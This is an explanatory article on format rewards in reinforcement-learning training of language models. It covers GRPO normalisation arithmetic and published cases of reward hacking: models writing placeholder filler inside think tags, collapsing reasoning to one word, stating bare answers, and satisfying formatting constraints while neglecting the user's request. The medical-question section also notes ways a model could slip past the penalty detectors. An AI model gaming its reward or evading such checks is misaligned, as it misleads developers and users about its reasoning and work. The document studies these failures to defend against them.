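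Another option is to reward a correct answer only when it is in the required layout. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) has no format reward, but its verifier checks only the text between the answer tags and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer. A correct answer outside the tags gets no reward, and neither does the right layout alone. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the base model, given a suitable prompt, often produced the right layout before any training and quickly mastered it during training. It also reports that complicated reward functions were unnecessary in preliminary experiments and warns that they could leave room for hacking.

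Sarangi and Salam combine a gate with a small bonus, in a scheme inspired by an earlier project called Logic-RL. A response earns 0.1 for correct format, and the program checks the answer only if the format is correct. A correct answer earns another 1, so the possible totals are 0, 0.1 and 1.1. The bonus helps the model learn the format, and a well-formed wrong answer earns less than a tenth of what a correct one earns.

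Developers can also subtract reward for bad format. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that checks its reasoning with code as it goes. The model has to stop properly and stay within a limit on tool calls, so a malformed response can waste computation as well as be hard to read. A response that gets stuck in a loop or times out receives $-\gamma W$, where $W$ is the weight of correctness. One with no extractable answer or a missing end tag receives $-\beta W$, where $\gamma > \beta > 0$. A well-formed response receives a base bonus $\alpha$ plus $W$ if it is correct, or $\alpha - W$ if it is wrong, before some smaller deductions.

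The penalties need careful ordering because a wrong answer is penalized more than no answer if $\beta$ is below $1 - \alpha/W$. A model that is likely to be wrong then earns more reward by leaving its answer out. That may be acceptable if the developers want it to abstain, but if they only wanted clean output, the model is exploiting the penalty.

The designs differ most in how they reward a correct answer in the wrong place. Suppose a weak model writes eight responses to a maths problem. Two are correct but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and four are wrong and unboxed. The table shows the GRPO advantages under each design. The bonus designs use a verifier that can find an answer anywhere in the response, and the penalty design gives a boxed wrong answer a score of 0.

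| Design | Right, no box | Wrong, boxed | Wrong, no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accuracy plus bonus of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Accuracy plus bonus of 0.1 | +1.72 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Bonus paid only on correct answers | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Gate without bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate plus bonus of 0.1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of −1 for a missing box | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

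With the penalty, the two correct but unboxed solutions and the two boxed wrong ones swap the advantages they had under accuracy alone, so training discourages the correct solutions and reinforces the wrong ones. The gate with a small bonus has exactly the same effect on this group, even though a bonus of 0.1 looks much gentler than a penalty of −1. The model learns only to box its answers until some correct answers appear inside boxes, and the gate then rewards those most.

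### What GRPO does to the weight

The small bonus behaves like the large penalty because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. The effect is easiest to see when all eight responses are wrong and four have the required format. With a format reward of weight $w$, four responses receive $w$ and four receive 0. The mean is $w/2$ and so is the standard deviation, which gives the advantages

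$$\frac{w - w/2}{w/2} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - w/2}{w/2} = -1.$$

Li and colleagues point out that the weight of the format bonus cancels whenever no response in a group is correct, because the rewards then take only two values. A bonus of 0.001 would then push the model towards the format as hard as a bonus of 1. If $K$ of $n$ responses receive the higher value, the advantages are $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$ for those and $-\sqrt{K/(n-K)}$ for the others. If only one of eight wrong responses is well-formed, it therefore gets +2.65, the same as a single correct answer when accuracy is the only reward.

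A weak model often gets every answer in a group wrong. If it solves a problem 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one. At 10 percent, the share is still 43 percent.

The weight matters again once a response is correct. Suppose one of the eight responses is correct and formatted, three are wrong but formatted, and four are neither correct nor formatted. At weight 1, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.696. At weight 0.1, they are 1.1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.353. The table shows the resulting advantages and those from Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

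| Response | GRPO, weight 1 | GRPO, weight 0.1 | Dr. GRPO, weight 1 | Dr. GRPO, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and formatted (1) | +1.98 | +2.62 | +1.375 | +0.925 |
| Wrong but formatted (3) | +0.54 | −0.21 | +0.375 | −0.075 |
| Neither (4) | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.625 | −0.175 |

At weight 1, GRPO reinforces the wrong answers that have the right format. At weight 0.1 it discourages them, though less than the wrong answers without the format. The change of sign comes at a weight of 0.25. In general, a wrong but formatted response lies above the group mean when

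$$w > \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of unformatted responses}}.$$

A small weight can therefore be too large early in training, when correct answers are scarce and most responses lack the format. In a group of 16 with one correct answer and 12 unformatted responses, any weight above about 0.083, such as 0.1, reinforces formatted wrong answers. If no answer is correct, any positive weight reinforces them.

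Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It uses only the difference from the group mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

Liu and colleagues wanted to correct two biases in GRPO. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, which gives more weight to questions on which the rewards vary little. It also divides by the length of each response, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions.

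Dr. GRPO doesn't change the threshold, because the sign of an advantage depends only on the subtraction. A format reward of weight 1 still reinforces the three wrong answers in the table. But the weight now affects the size of the advantages in groups without a correct answer. When all eight responses in a group are wrong and four have the format, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 at weight 1, and +0.05 and −0.05 at weight 0.1. At weight 0.1, the push towards the format is about one eighteenth of the push that the correct answer receives in the table, compared with more than a third under GRPO.

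*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for large groups and a reward of 1 or 0, dividing by the standard deviation makes training follow the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the gradient of the success rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. On a question the model never solves, the share $f$ of formatted responses replaces $p$, and the format reward's weight $w$ cancels. The slope is 2 when half the responses have the format and about 10 when one in a hundred does. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, follows the gradient of $wf$, whose slope is always $w$.

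There is little evidence yet that Dr. GRPO improves accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares GRPO variants on a billion-parameter model that solves school word problems. After 80 training steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, a gap no larger than the spread between runs. The case for using Dr. GRPO with a small format reward is therefore based on the arithmetic.

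Another remedy is to normalise rewards over the whole batch of questions, as Sarangi and Salam do with an algorithm called REINFORCE++. In a hypothetical batch of 64 responses, 32 are correct and formatted, 28 are wrong but formatted, and 4 are wrong and unformatted. With their rewards of 1.1, 0.1 and 0, the wrong responses have advantages of −0.97 with the format and −1.17 without it. This gap of 0.2 is the same even on a question where every answer is wrong, whereas GRPO would make it 2 if half the responses to that question had the format.

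*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, partly to distinguish combinations with the same total, such as a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with them. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that this also stops the reward with the largest scale from dominating the shared standard deviation. But separate normalisation cancels any weight that developers put on the format reward beforehand. In the group from the table, the wrong but formatted responses would get +0.62 whatever that weight was. Developers can restore the weight by multiplying the format advantage by it after normalisation. With a weight of 0.1, those responses would get −0.28.

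### Strict formats and weak base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on maths problems with GRPO. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with nothing for format. For two of the models, they compared it with a stricter reward that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a box.

Under the strict reward, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy later fell and its reasoning became shorter. Under the standard reward, Llama's average score over several maths benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 percent and Qwen's from 40.3 to 55.2 percent.

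Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models cannot follow the format at first, so the penalty falls on correct attempts. This can reverse the update, as the table of designs shows. The explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, because Qwen left few answers unboxed. The experiment compares a harsh penalty with no format reward, so it doesn't show that a small bonus would do the same damage.

A prompt that asks for a format can lower a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested base models before any training, with and without the template that DeepSeek wrote for R1-Zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five maths benchmarks when it received only the question, and 0.0 percent with the template. A smaller version of the model fell from 33.1 to 7.9 percent. By contrast, the template made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer the question at all. Liu and colleagues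 then trained the smaller Qwen model with different templates, rewarding only accuracy. With a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40 percent under each template, so training could recover the accuracy initially lost.

These results help explain why a gate worked for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. A gate gives a reward only when a response is both correct and well formed. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time, regardless of layout. If 90 percent of its responses are well formed, about 80 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one rewarded response. If only 5 percent are well formed, about 8 percent of groups will, and the model learns nothing from most questions. Developers can measure both rates on the untrained model, then decide whether it needs a bonus, a looser verifier or a different prompt.

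A weak model may not need a format reward to get started. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports that the same training setup more than doubled accuracy when the prompt contained three worked examples, but barely helped when it contained only the question. Developers can also fine-tune the model on worked solutions first. Zeng and colleagues tried this with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and about 15,000 short solutions. The model was much more accurate at the start of reinforcement learning, but its accuracy peaked lower than when reinforcement learning started from the base model. The loss was greater after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100. A short-lived format bonus may do less harm if the model already solves some problems and only needs to learn the format.

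### How a combined reward drifts

Li and colleagues call the drift towards an easy side reward multi-reward hacking, and describe it as a property of the combination rather than of any single reward. The format reward is meant to help the verifier find the answer. A boxed guess does that, so the model hasn't exploited the format reward. But if training replaces attempts at the problem with boxed guesses, the model has still hacked the combined reward.

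The early part of a run can be misleading. In the simulation by Li and colleagues with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the model starts with 45 percent serious attempts, 5 percent easy responses and 50 percent responses that earn nothing. Serious attempts become more common at first, because they earn more than the responses that earn nothing and the model already produces many of them. Once few of those zero-reward responses remain, easy responses replace serious attempts. If R* gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and the side property 0.1, the model's score under R* rises and then falls towards 0.19, whereas a model that always made serious attempts would score 0.83.

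Reducing the weight of the side reward may only delay this. In one experiment, Li and colleagues added a reward for a negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5 percent of the problems. At all the side weights they tried on Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.1 to 0.5, nearly all answers became negative and only 2 to 3 percent were correct, compared with 31 percent after training on correctness alone. The larger Qwen3-4B avoided the collapse at a weight of 0.1. It solved 61.6 percent of problems in at least one of four attempts, close to the 63.4 percent it reached with correctness alone. When the side reward was for brevity, however, both models collapsed at a weight of 0.1.

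Changing the normalisation didn't solve the problem either. With equal weights for correctness and brevity, Dr. GRPO brought Qwen3-4B to 21.2 percent on the same measure, and normalising each reward separately brought it to 21.7 percent. *GDPO*, by contrast, reports that separate normalisation improved both format and correctness when a model learned to call tools. A likely reason is that a tool call usually has to be well formed to be correct, so the format and correctness rewards compete less than those for brevity and correctness.

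The direction of a gate also matters. Li and colleagues tried paying for correctness only when the response was short. Qwen3-4B then reached 21.9 percent, with responses averaging nine tokens. Long correct solutions earned nothing, so the model was left with quick guesses that were occasionally right. The gate that worked in the comparison described earlier runs the other way and pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. With $R_P$ for correctness and $R_A$ for the side property, each 1 or 0, their formula is

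$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer without the side property earns 0.5, and a correct answer with it earns 1.

A developer who wants readable output could use this formula with format as the side property, provided the verifier can find answers outside the tags. The formula would not help a model that never answers correctly, because it would get no format reward either. That model needs a bonus that doesn't depend on correctness to get started. This kind of bonus can cause drift, so the developer should record when it will end.

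Li and colleagues tested side rewards for brevity, negative answers and, for programs, short running times, but they did not test a format reward. Think tags are easier to combine with a correct solution than any of these, so a bonus for tags should usually cause less drift. This is not guaranteed, as the video model that learned to avoid its own tools showed.

Li and colleagues also describe a trial that developers can run before combining rewards. They trained a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measured how unlikely each copy's responses were under the original model, averaged per token. By this measure, copies trained on a side reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far from the original model on maths problems as copies trained on correctness. Li and colleagues use this distance to decide which reward should control the gate, though they caution that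 a small distance doesn't prove that a reward matches R*. Developers could run the same trial with a format reward to see which behaviour earns it most easily, and add that behaviour to the record before the main run.

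## How models pass a format check without doing what it was for

Published training runs include many examples of models earning a format reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. On logic puzzles, medical exam questions and questions about sound recordings, models have used the required tags but left out the reasoning or put it elsewhere. In instruction following, where users themselves ask for the layout, models have produced it while barely answering the question.

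### Knights, knaves and a loose rule

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave who had made a true statement, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with exactly one solution, so a simple rule can check the answer. A random guess about seven characters has only a 1 in 128 chance of being right.

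Xie and colleagues prompted the model to put its reasoning between think tags and each character's identity between answer tags. They checked the layout with a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. With an early, loose version of this check, they consistently saw what they call reward hacking. The table lists the seven behaviours they describe, with the kind of check that could catch each.

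| Behaviour | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|
| Answering directly, without a think block | Each tag must appear exactly once |
| Returning to the thinking phase after answering | Each tag exactly once, in the right order |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | Each tag exactly once, if every guess has its own tags |
| Putting the reasoning inside the answer tags | A fixed form for the answer |
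| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | A fixed form for the answer |
| Giving a correct answer that the program cannot extract | A fixed form for the answer |
| Repeating the question or writing "thinking process here" | No check of layout alone |

One of the seven is a mistake rather than an exploit, because a model loses reward when it writes a correct answer in a form the program can't extract. The filler in the last row is an exploit, and the model's instructions may have suggested it by showing the layout with the placeholder "reasoning process here" between the think tags.

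Xie and colleagues tightened the rule step by step. The final version requires each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, the conclusion to be extractable and readable, and the thinking to include genuine reasoning. They describe no check for genuine reasoning, and a regular expression could not detect it. They also recommend ending the prompt with an opening think tag, which makes the layout much easier for a base model to follow.

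### What the scores reward

The final format score is +1 for a correct layout and −1 for an incorrect one. The answer score is +2 for an answer that fully matches the solution, −1.5 for a wrong answer, and −2 for an answer that is missing or the program cannot parse. Typical responses earn the following totals.

| Response | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reasoning, right answer | +1 | +2 | +3 |
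| Filler between the tags, right answer | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Real reasoning, wrong answer | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Filler between the tags, wrong answer | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Tags in order, no readable answer | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Right answer, tags missing | −1 | 0 or −2 | −1 or −3 |

The last row gives two totals because Xie and colleagues check the answer only after the layout passes, and they don't state the answer score for a response whose layout fails. Under either total, a right answer without tags scores lower than a wrong answer with them, as in the gated designs discussed earlier.

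The rows with filler assume that it slips past the layout check. If so, a well-formed response that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

$$3p - 0.5(1-p) = 3.5p - 0.5,$$

whether the text between the tags is reasoning or filler. Reasoning only earns more if it makes the answer more accurate. On these puzzles it makes a large difference. On a puzzle with seven characters, a random guess in the right layout earns about −0.47 on average. The trained model solved 80 percent of such puzzles, which corresponds to an average of 2.3.

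Xie and colleagues call the resulting reward system "nearly unhackable", and their results suggest that the model did not come to rely on filler in this run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19 to 89 percent. On puzzles with eight characters, which it had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 1 to 67 percent. A model that wrote only "thinking process here" could hardly have improved this much. Responses also grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, but this is weaker evidence because, in another comparison by Xie and colleagues, one model's responses grew longer without any gain in accuracy and another's grew shorter as its accuracy rose.

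However, a good run on hard puzzles doesn't establish the claim about the reward. Xie and colleagues refined the rule by watching outputs for hacking, but they don't report how often each exploit occurred before and after the change. The table of totals also shows that filler earns the same reward as reasoning when the answer is the same. The difficulty of the puzzles probably did more to prevent hacking than the format rule did. If a model can answer correctly without writing out any steps, the same kind of reward no longer favours real reasoning.

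### Answers revealed early in medical questions

Multiple-choice medical questions offer less protection, because a model can guess correctly among four options a quarter of the time, or may already know the answer. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to stop two behaviours that an earlier project, Med-RLVR, had identified. In one example, the question describes a man who has had itchy, watery eyes for a week. Between the think tags, the model states only that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment, and then gives the matching letter. In another, the model works through the options step by step, but outside the think tags.

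Tarek and Beheshti treat both as reward hacking, but the damage differs. The answer about eye drops contains no reasoning for a doctor to check. In the other response, the reasoning is complete but in the wrong place, which is mainly a problem for a program that reads only the text between the tags.

Their composite reward subtracts a penalty for each behaviour:

$$R_{\text{total}} = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

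The main term $R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 if both are wrong. The definition does not cover a right answer in the wrong format. To compute $P_{\text{answer}}$, a program turns the text between the think tags into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. The structural penalty is a fixed amount, applied when too many words come before the opening think tag.

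If the sentence about eye drops has a similarity of 0.8 and the layout otherwise counts as correct, the response earns 0.6 instead of 1. That should discourage the habit, but a model could still evade both detectors. It could dilute a bare answer with irrelevant sentences until the similarity fell below the threshold. It could also move its reasoning after the closing think tag, where the structural penalty doesn't count words.

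Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. They tested the models on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The table gives accuracy and the share of responses that the detectors flagged, which they call the hacking rate.

| Model | MedQA: accuracy | MedQA: flagged | MMLU-Pro health: accuracy | MMLU-Pro health: flagged |
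|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Trained without the penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Trained with the penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Trained without the penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Trained with the penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |

For Qwen, the penalties sharply reduced the flagged behaviour without lowering accuracy. For Llama, they helped on MedQA but not on the other health questions, where training with the penalties led to the highest share of flagged responses and the lowest accuracy. Tarek and Beheshti suspect that Llama lacked the broader knowledge those questions require.

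The term "hacking rate" is misleading, since the detectors flagged 60 percent of Qwen's responses before this training had rewarded any response. Those responses failed the format check but did not hack this reward. The same detectors are used to measure the rate and to apply the penalty, so a low rate could mean that the model reasons properly or that it has learned to avoid detection.

Other checks in the study don't settle this. Two language models that judged the responses showed no agreement about reward hacking, with correlations of 0.00 for Llama trained with the penalties and −0.12 for Llama trained without them. Fifteen people preferred the penalised model's responses more than five times as often as those of the model before training, but this doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of training in general.

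### Tags without reasoning

A model can keep producing its tags throughout a training run while writing less and less reasoning between them. *Escape the Language Prior* (Xiao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, a model that accepts sound as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. The reward depended mainly on the exact answer and the required tags. The reward for correct answers climbed to 0.83, while the average length of the reasoning fell from 62.6 words to 1.75 by step 996.

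Early in training, the model described crowing and clucking, ruled out a parrot, a horse and a duck, and concluded that the sound was a rooster. Later, it wrote "chicken" at the start of its reasoning and filled the rest with circular justification. By step 996, it wrote "sheep" between the reasoning tags and again between the answer tags.

Xiao and colleagues also used a consistency reward in their main experiments. A second language model checked that the reasoning didn't contradict the answer or break off early. They say they applied the same training method to this model. This check can't do much to prevent the collapse, because a single word that repeats the answer doesn't contradict it.

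Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's existing preference for brief answers and to the lower risk of a formatting error in a short response. GRPO's division by response length may also have contributed, since it gives each token in a successful short response more weight in the update than each token in a successful long one. The starting model matters too, since a sister model built for long reasoning still averaged 477 tokens per response when trained with the same algorithm.

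In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when reasoning is optional. They trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters using two format rewards. The strict reward required a think block followed by an answer block. The flexible reward also accepted alternating blocks or an answer block alone, and scored each format equally. The prompt told the models they could think whenever they felt it was appropriate.

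With the flexible reward, every run ended with a model that used only the answer block. Accuracy was lower than with the strict reward in 21 of 24 comparisons across mathematics, programming, logic and planning. On a set of school word problems, for example, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 85.5 percent with the flexible reward and 92.4 percent with the strict one.

Sanyal and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, but an exploit should at least earn more reward than the behaviour it replaces, and their reward values suggest that this one did not. A right answer earned 3, a wrong one lost 5, and any accepted layout added 3. If the test scores reflect accuracy in training, Qwen's answer-only responses earned about 4.84 on average. If it had kept the think block and been right 92.4 percent of the time, it would have earned about 5.39 under the same flexible reward. The model therefore settled on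 a layout that was easy to learn and missed one with a higher reward, much like the video model that stopped using its tools.

Sanyal and colleagues' abstract also states that the collapse persists when the full layout has up to four times the reward weight, but in the corresponding experiment the collapse was temporary. The models earned a reward of 1 for putting the final answer in a box, another 2 if the box was inside answer tags, and another 4 if a think block came first. They learned the box first and made little progress on the rest for 150 to 200 steps, then learned the answer tags and the full layout together. The lasting preference for the simplest layout comes from experiments in which all layouts earned the same reward.

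An answer block on its own can still contain reasoning. In one example, a model works out the speeds of a ship and a river inside the answer tags. Some reasoning therefore moved into the answer block, although responses did become shorter. In one run, the model switched to this short layout at around step 600, when it moved sharply away from its reference copy and its reward surged. When Sanyal and colleagues penalised such drift more heavily, the model didn't switch and its reward stayed lower.

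### Exploit or efficiency

The audio model's one-word reasoning might be sensible, because if it can recognise a sheep directly, writing 60 words about the sound first wastes computation. Whether it is an exploit again depends on the recorded purpose of the tags. The word "sheep" is enough if the tags only help a program find the answer, but it is an exploit if people are meant to check how the model reached that answer.

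Developers may also require reasoning because they expect it to improve the answers, in which case they need to know whether accuracy falls without it. Sanyal and colleagues found that it usually did. The audio study doesn't show whether it did, because Xiao and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out questions for the run that collapsed. They also trained the same model with their own method, which encourages attention to the recording throughout the response. This kept the reasoning at 53.7 words on average, but accuracy on a held-out benchmark was 75.9 percent, slightly below the 76.5 percent before training. Longer reasoning didn't improve this model's answers, so the collapse to short reasoning may have lowered accuracy only slightly.

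If the model doesn't need any steps, the almost empty think block of the final stage is arguably more honest than the circular argument of the intermediate stage. A reader who sees only "sheep" knows there is nothing to check, but could mistake a paragraph that argues in a circle for "chicken" for the reason behind the answer. If the purpose is readable reasoning, both are exploits, but the longer one is more likely to mislead. A minimum word count would therefore be a poor fix, since it could bring back the circular paragraph.

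The better fix also depends on the purpose of the format check. Developers who only need the answer can stop asking for reasoning. Those who want reasoning can start from a model that already reasons at length, or train their current model on questions it can't answer without intermediate steps, like the puzzles with seven characters.

### Constraints met, requests neglected

In instruction following, the format is part of what the user asks for. A user might ask for an explanation and require that it contain exactly five numbers. IFBench, a widely used benchmark, adds such constraints to ordinary requests. A program checks whether the response satisfies the constraints, but not whether it answers the request.

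Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show that a model can satisfy a format constraint while giving a much worse answer. When one request had no constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation, which three language models used as judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. This satisfied the constraint, but the judges' rating fell to 2.00.

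This example shows only task gaming, because we can't tell from it which reward produced the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared openly released OLMo 3 models from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. RLVR also included other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint reward.

In their own experiments, Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a thinking mode, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The training reward was the share of constraints that a response satisfied. The table gives averages over these five set-ups and includes results for CALIF, the correction they propose.

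| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on the constraint reward alone lowered quality in every set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored quality and played no part in the training reward, so this evidence is more independent than the hacking rates in the medical study. Users want an answer that meets the constraint, but the reward covers only the constraint, just as the cleaning robot's reward covers only the attic.

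Yoon and colleagues trace the omission with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. For a given prompt, the probability of a response is then proportional to a product:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x) \cdot p(c \mid x, y).$$

A good response should be likely given the request alone (the factor $p(y \mid x)$) and should also satisfy the constraints (the factor $p(c \mid x, y)$). The program rewards a response only for satisfying the constraints.

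Yoon and colleagues cite two earlier fixes, both from 2025, that use a second model to cover what the format check misses. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. Guo and colleagues (not the DeepSeek team) added an intent check, in which a language model judges whether the response fulfils the instruction. Both methods require storing and running an extra model during training, and a language model used as a judge can also be swayed by features such as formatting.

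CALIF instead uses the frozen reference copy that GRPO already keeps. It measures how likely a response is, per token, given the request without the constraints. Rewarding this likelihood directly led to repeated phrases, which are highly predictable but not useful. Yoon and colleagues therefore set a lower and an upper limit for each prompt. Before training, the model answers once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihood of the constrained answer becomes the lower limit $\ell_0$, and that of the unconstrained answer becomes the upper limit $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0$ is at most $\ell_1$, the reward works as follows:

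- Below $\ell_0$, the response keeps its constraint reward.
- Between the limits, it also receives a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above $\ell_1$, it receives nothing, so the model can't gain from repetitive text.

An empty response that satisfies a single constraint can earn the full constraint reward of 1, while a proper answer earns 1.1. When every response in a group earns the full constraint reward, GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the bonus, so proper answers get clearly higher advantages than empty ones. The size of a format reward cancels in the same way when every answer is wrong. But if two responses in a group of eight earn 1.1, two earn 1 and four earn nothing, the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90 and −1.00, and the update reinforces empty responses almost as strongly as proper answers. The bonus therefore has the most effect on prompts where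 the model already satisfies the constraint.

CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points, less than half the gain from the constraint reward alone. But part of that larger gain came from responses that hardly answered the request. On prompts where the model failed the constraints before training and satisfied them afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the constraint reward alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. The two figures may cover different prompts, and CALIF may have succeeded on the easier ones. A demanding constraint also makes a good answer harder to write, so some loss of quality can be legitimate.

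Yoon and colleagues' results on three other benchmarks, which score responses against detailed criteria, support the correction more clearly. CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the constraint reward alone. The method assumes that the starting model answers the plain request well, because otherwise a likely response may not be a good one.

### Verdicts and repairs

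| What developers paid for | What the model did | What the term was for | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think and answer tags in logic puzzles | Wrote "thinking process here" | Reasoning before the answer | Exploit | Check the content as well as the tags; use puzzles that need reasoning |
| Think and answer tags in logic puzzles | Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | Separating the reasoning from the answer | Exploit if the loose rule accepts it | Require each tag once, in order, and a fixed form for the answer |
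| An answer the program can extract | Wrote a correct answer in the wrong form | Letting the verifier find the answer | Mistake, because it loses reward | Make the layout easier or the extraction more flexible |
| Right answers and tags in medical questions | Stated the answer in the think block without reasons | Reasoning that people can check | Exploit | Penalise bare answers, and measure the result with a separate detector |
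| Right answers and tags in audio questions | Reduced its reasoning to one word | Readable reasoning, or only a findable answer | Exploit for readable reasoning; efficient for a findable answer | Start from a model that reasons at length, or stop asking for reasoning |
| Any accepted layout, including an answer alone | Dropped the think block and usually lost accuracy | Letting the model choose when to think | Poor learning, because thinking would have earned more | Pay only for the full layout if reasoning is needed |
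| Constraints that a program can check | Satisfied them but neglected the request | Answering the request within the constraints | Exploit | Add an intent check or CALIF's likelihood bonus |

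## When a format reward raises test scores: better layout or better reasoning

A format reward can raise a model's test score even if the model gets no better at the subject. Many grading programs count an answer only if it appears in the required place, so a model that learns the layout gets credit for answers it could already work out. To find out whether its reasoning has also improved, a developer has to score the same responses again without requiring the layout.

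### Two ways to score the same responses

Strict extraction counts an answer only if it appears in the required place, such as a box or answer tags. Flexible extraction counts an answer wherever a program can find it, for example by taking the last number in the response. Suppose a developer trains a model with a format reward and scores it with both methods.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
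|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Flexible accuracy | 48% | 50% | +2 |
| Right answers in the wrong place | 18% | 0% | −18 |

Before training, the model answered 48 percent of the questions correctly, but the strict grader gave it credit for only 30 percent. After training, the grader credited every correct answer. Better layout therefore accounts for 18 points of the 20-point gain, and better reasoning can account for at most 2.

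A small experiment from 2026 produced nearly the same pattern. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on 100 school maths problems, with a reward for putting the right number between answer tags. Strict accuracy rose from 10.0 to 27.0 percent. Accuracy based on the last number in each response rose only from 26.5 to 28.2 percent, while the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7 to 89.0 percent. Better layout therefore accounted for about 15 of the 17 points gained in strict accuracy.

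Flexible extraction also makes mistakes. The same author had a larger language model judge 500 responses from the untrained model, and it counted 140 as correct. The strict rule credited only 44 of these. A rule that took the last number as the answer credited 128, along with 5 responses that were wrong. An even looser rule, which accepted the right number anywhere in the response, credited 135 but also 57 wrong ones, because the right number can appear in the working of a response that ends with a different answer. This rule would have put the model's accuracy at 38 percent instead of 28.

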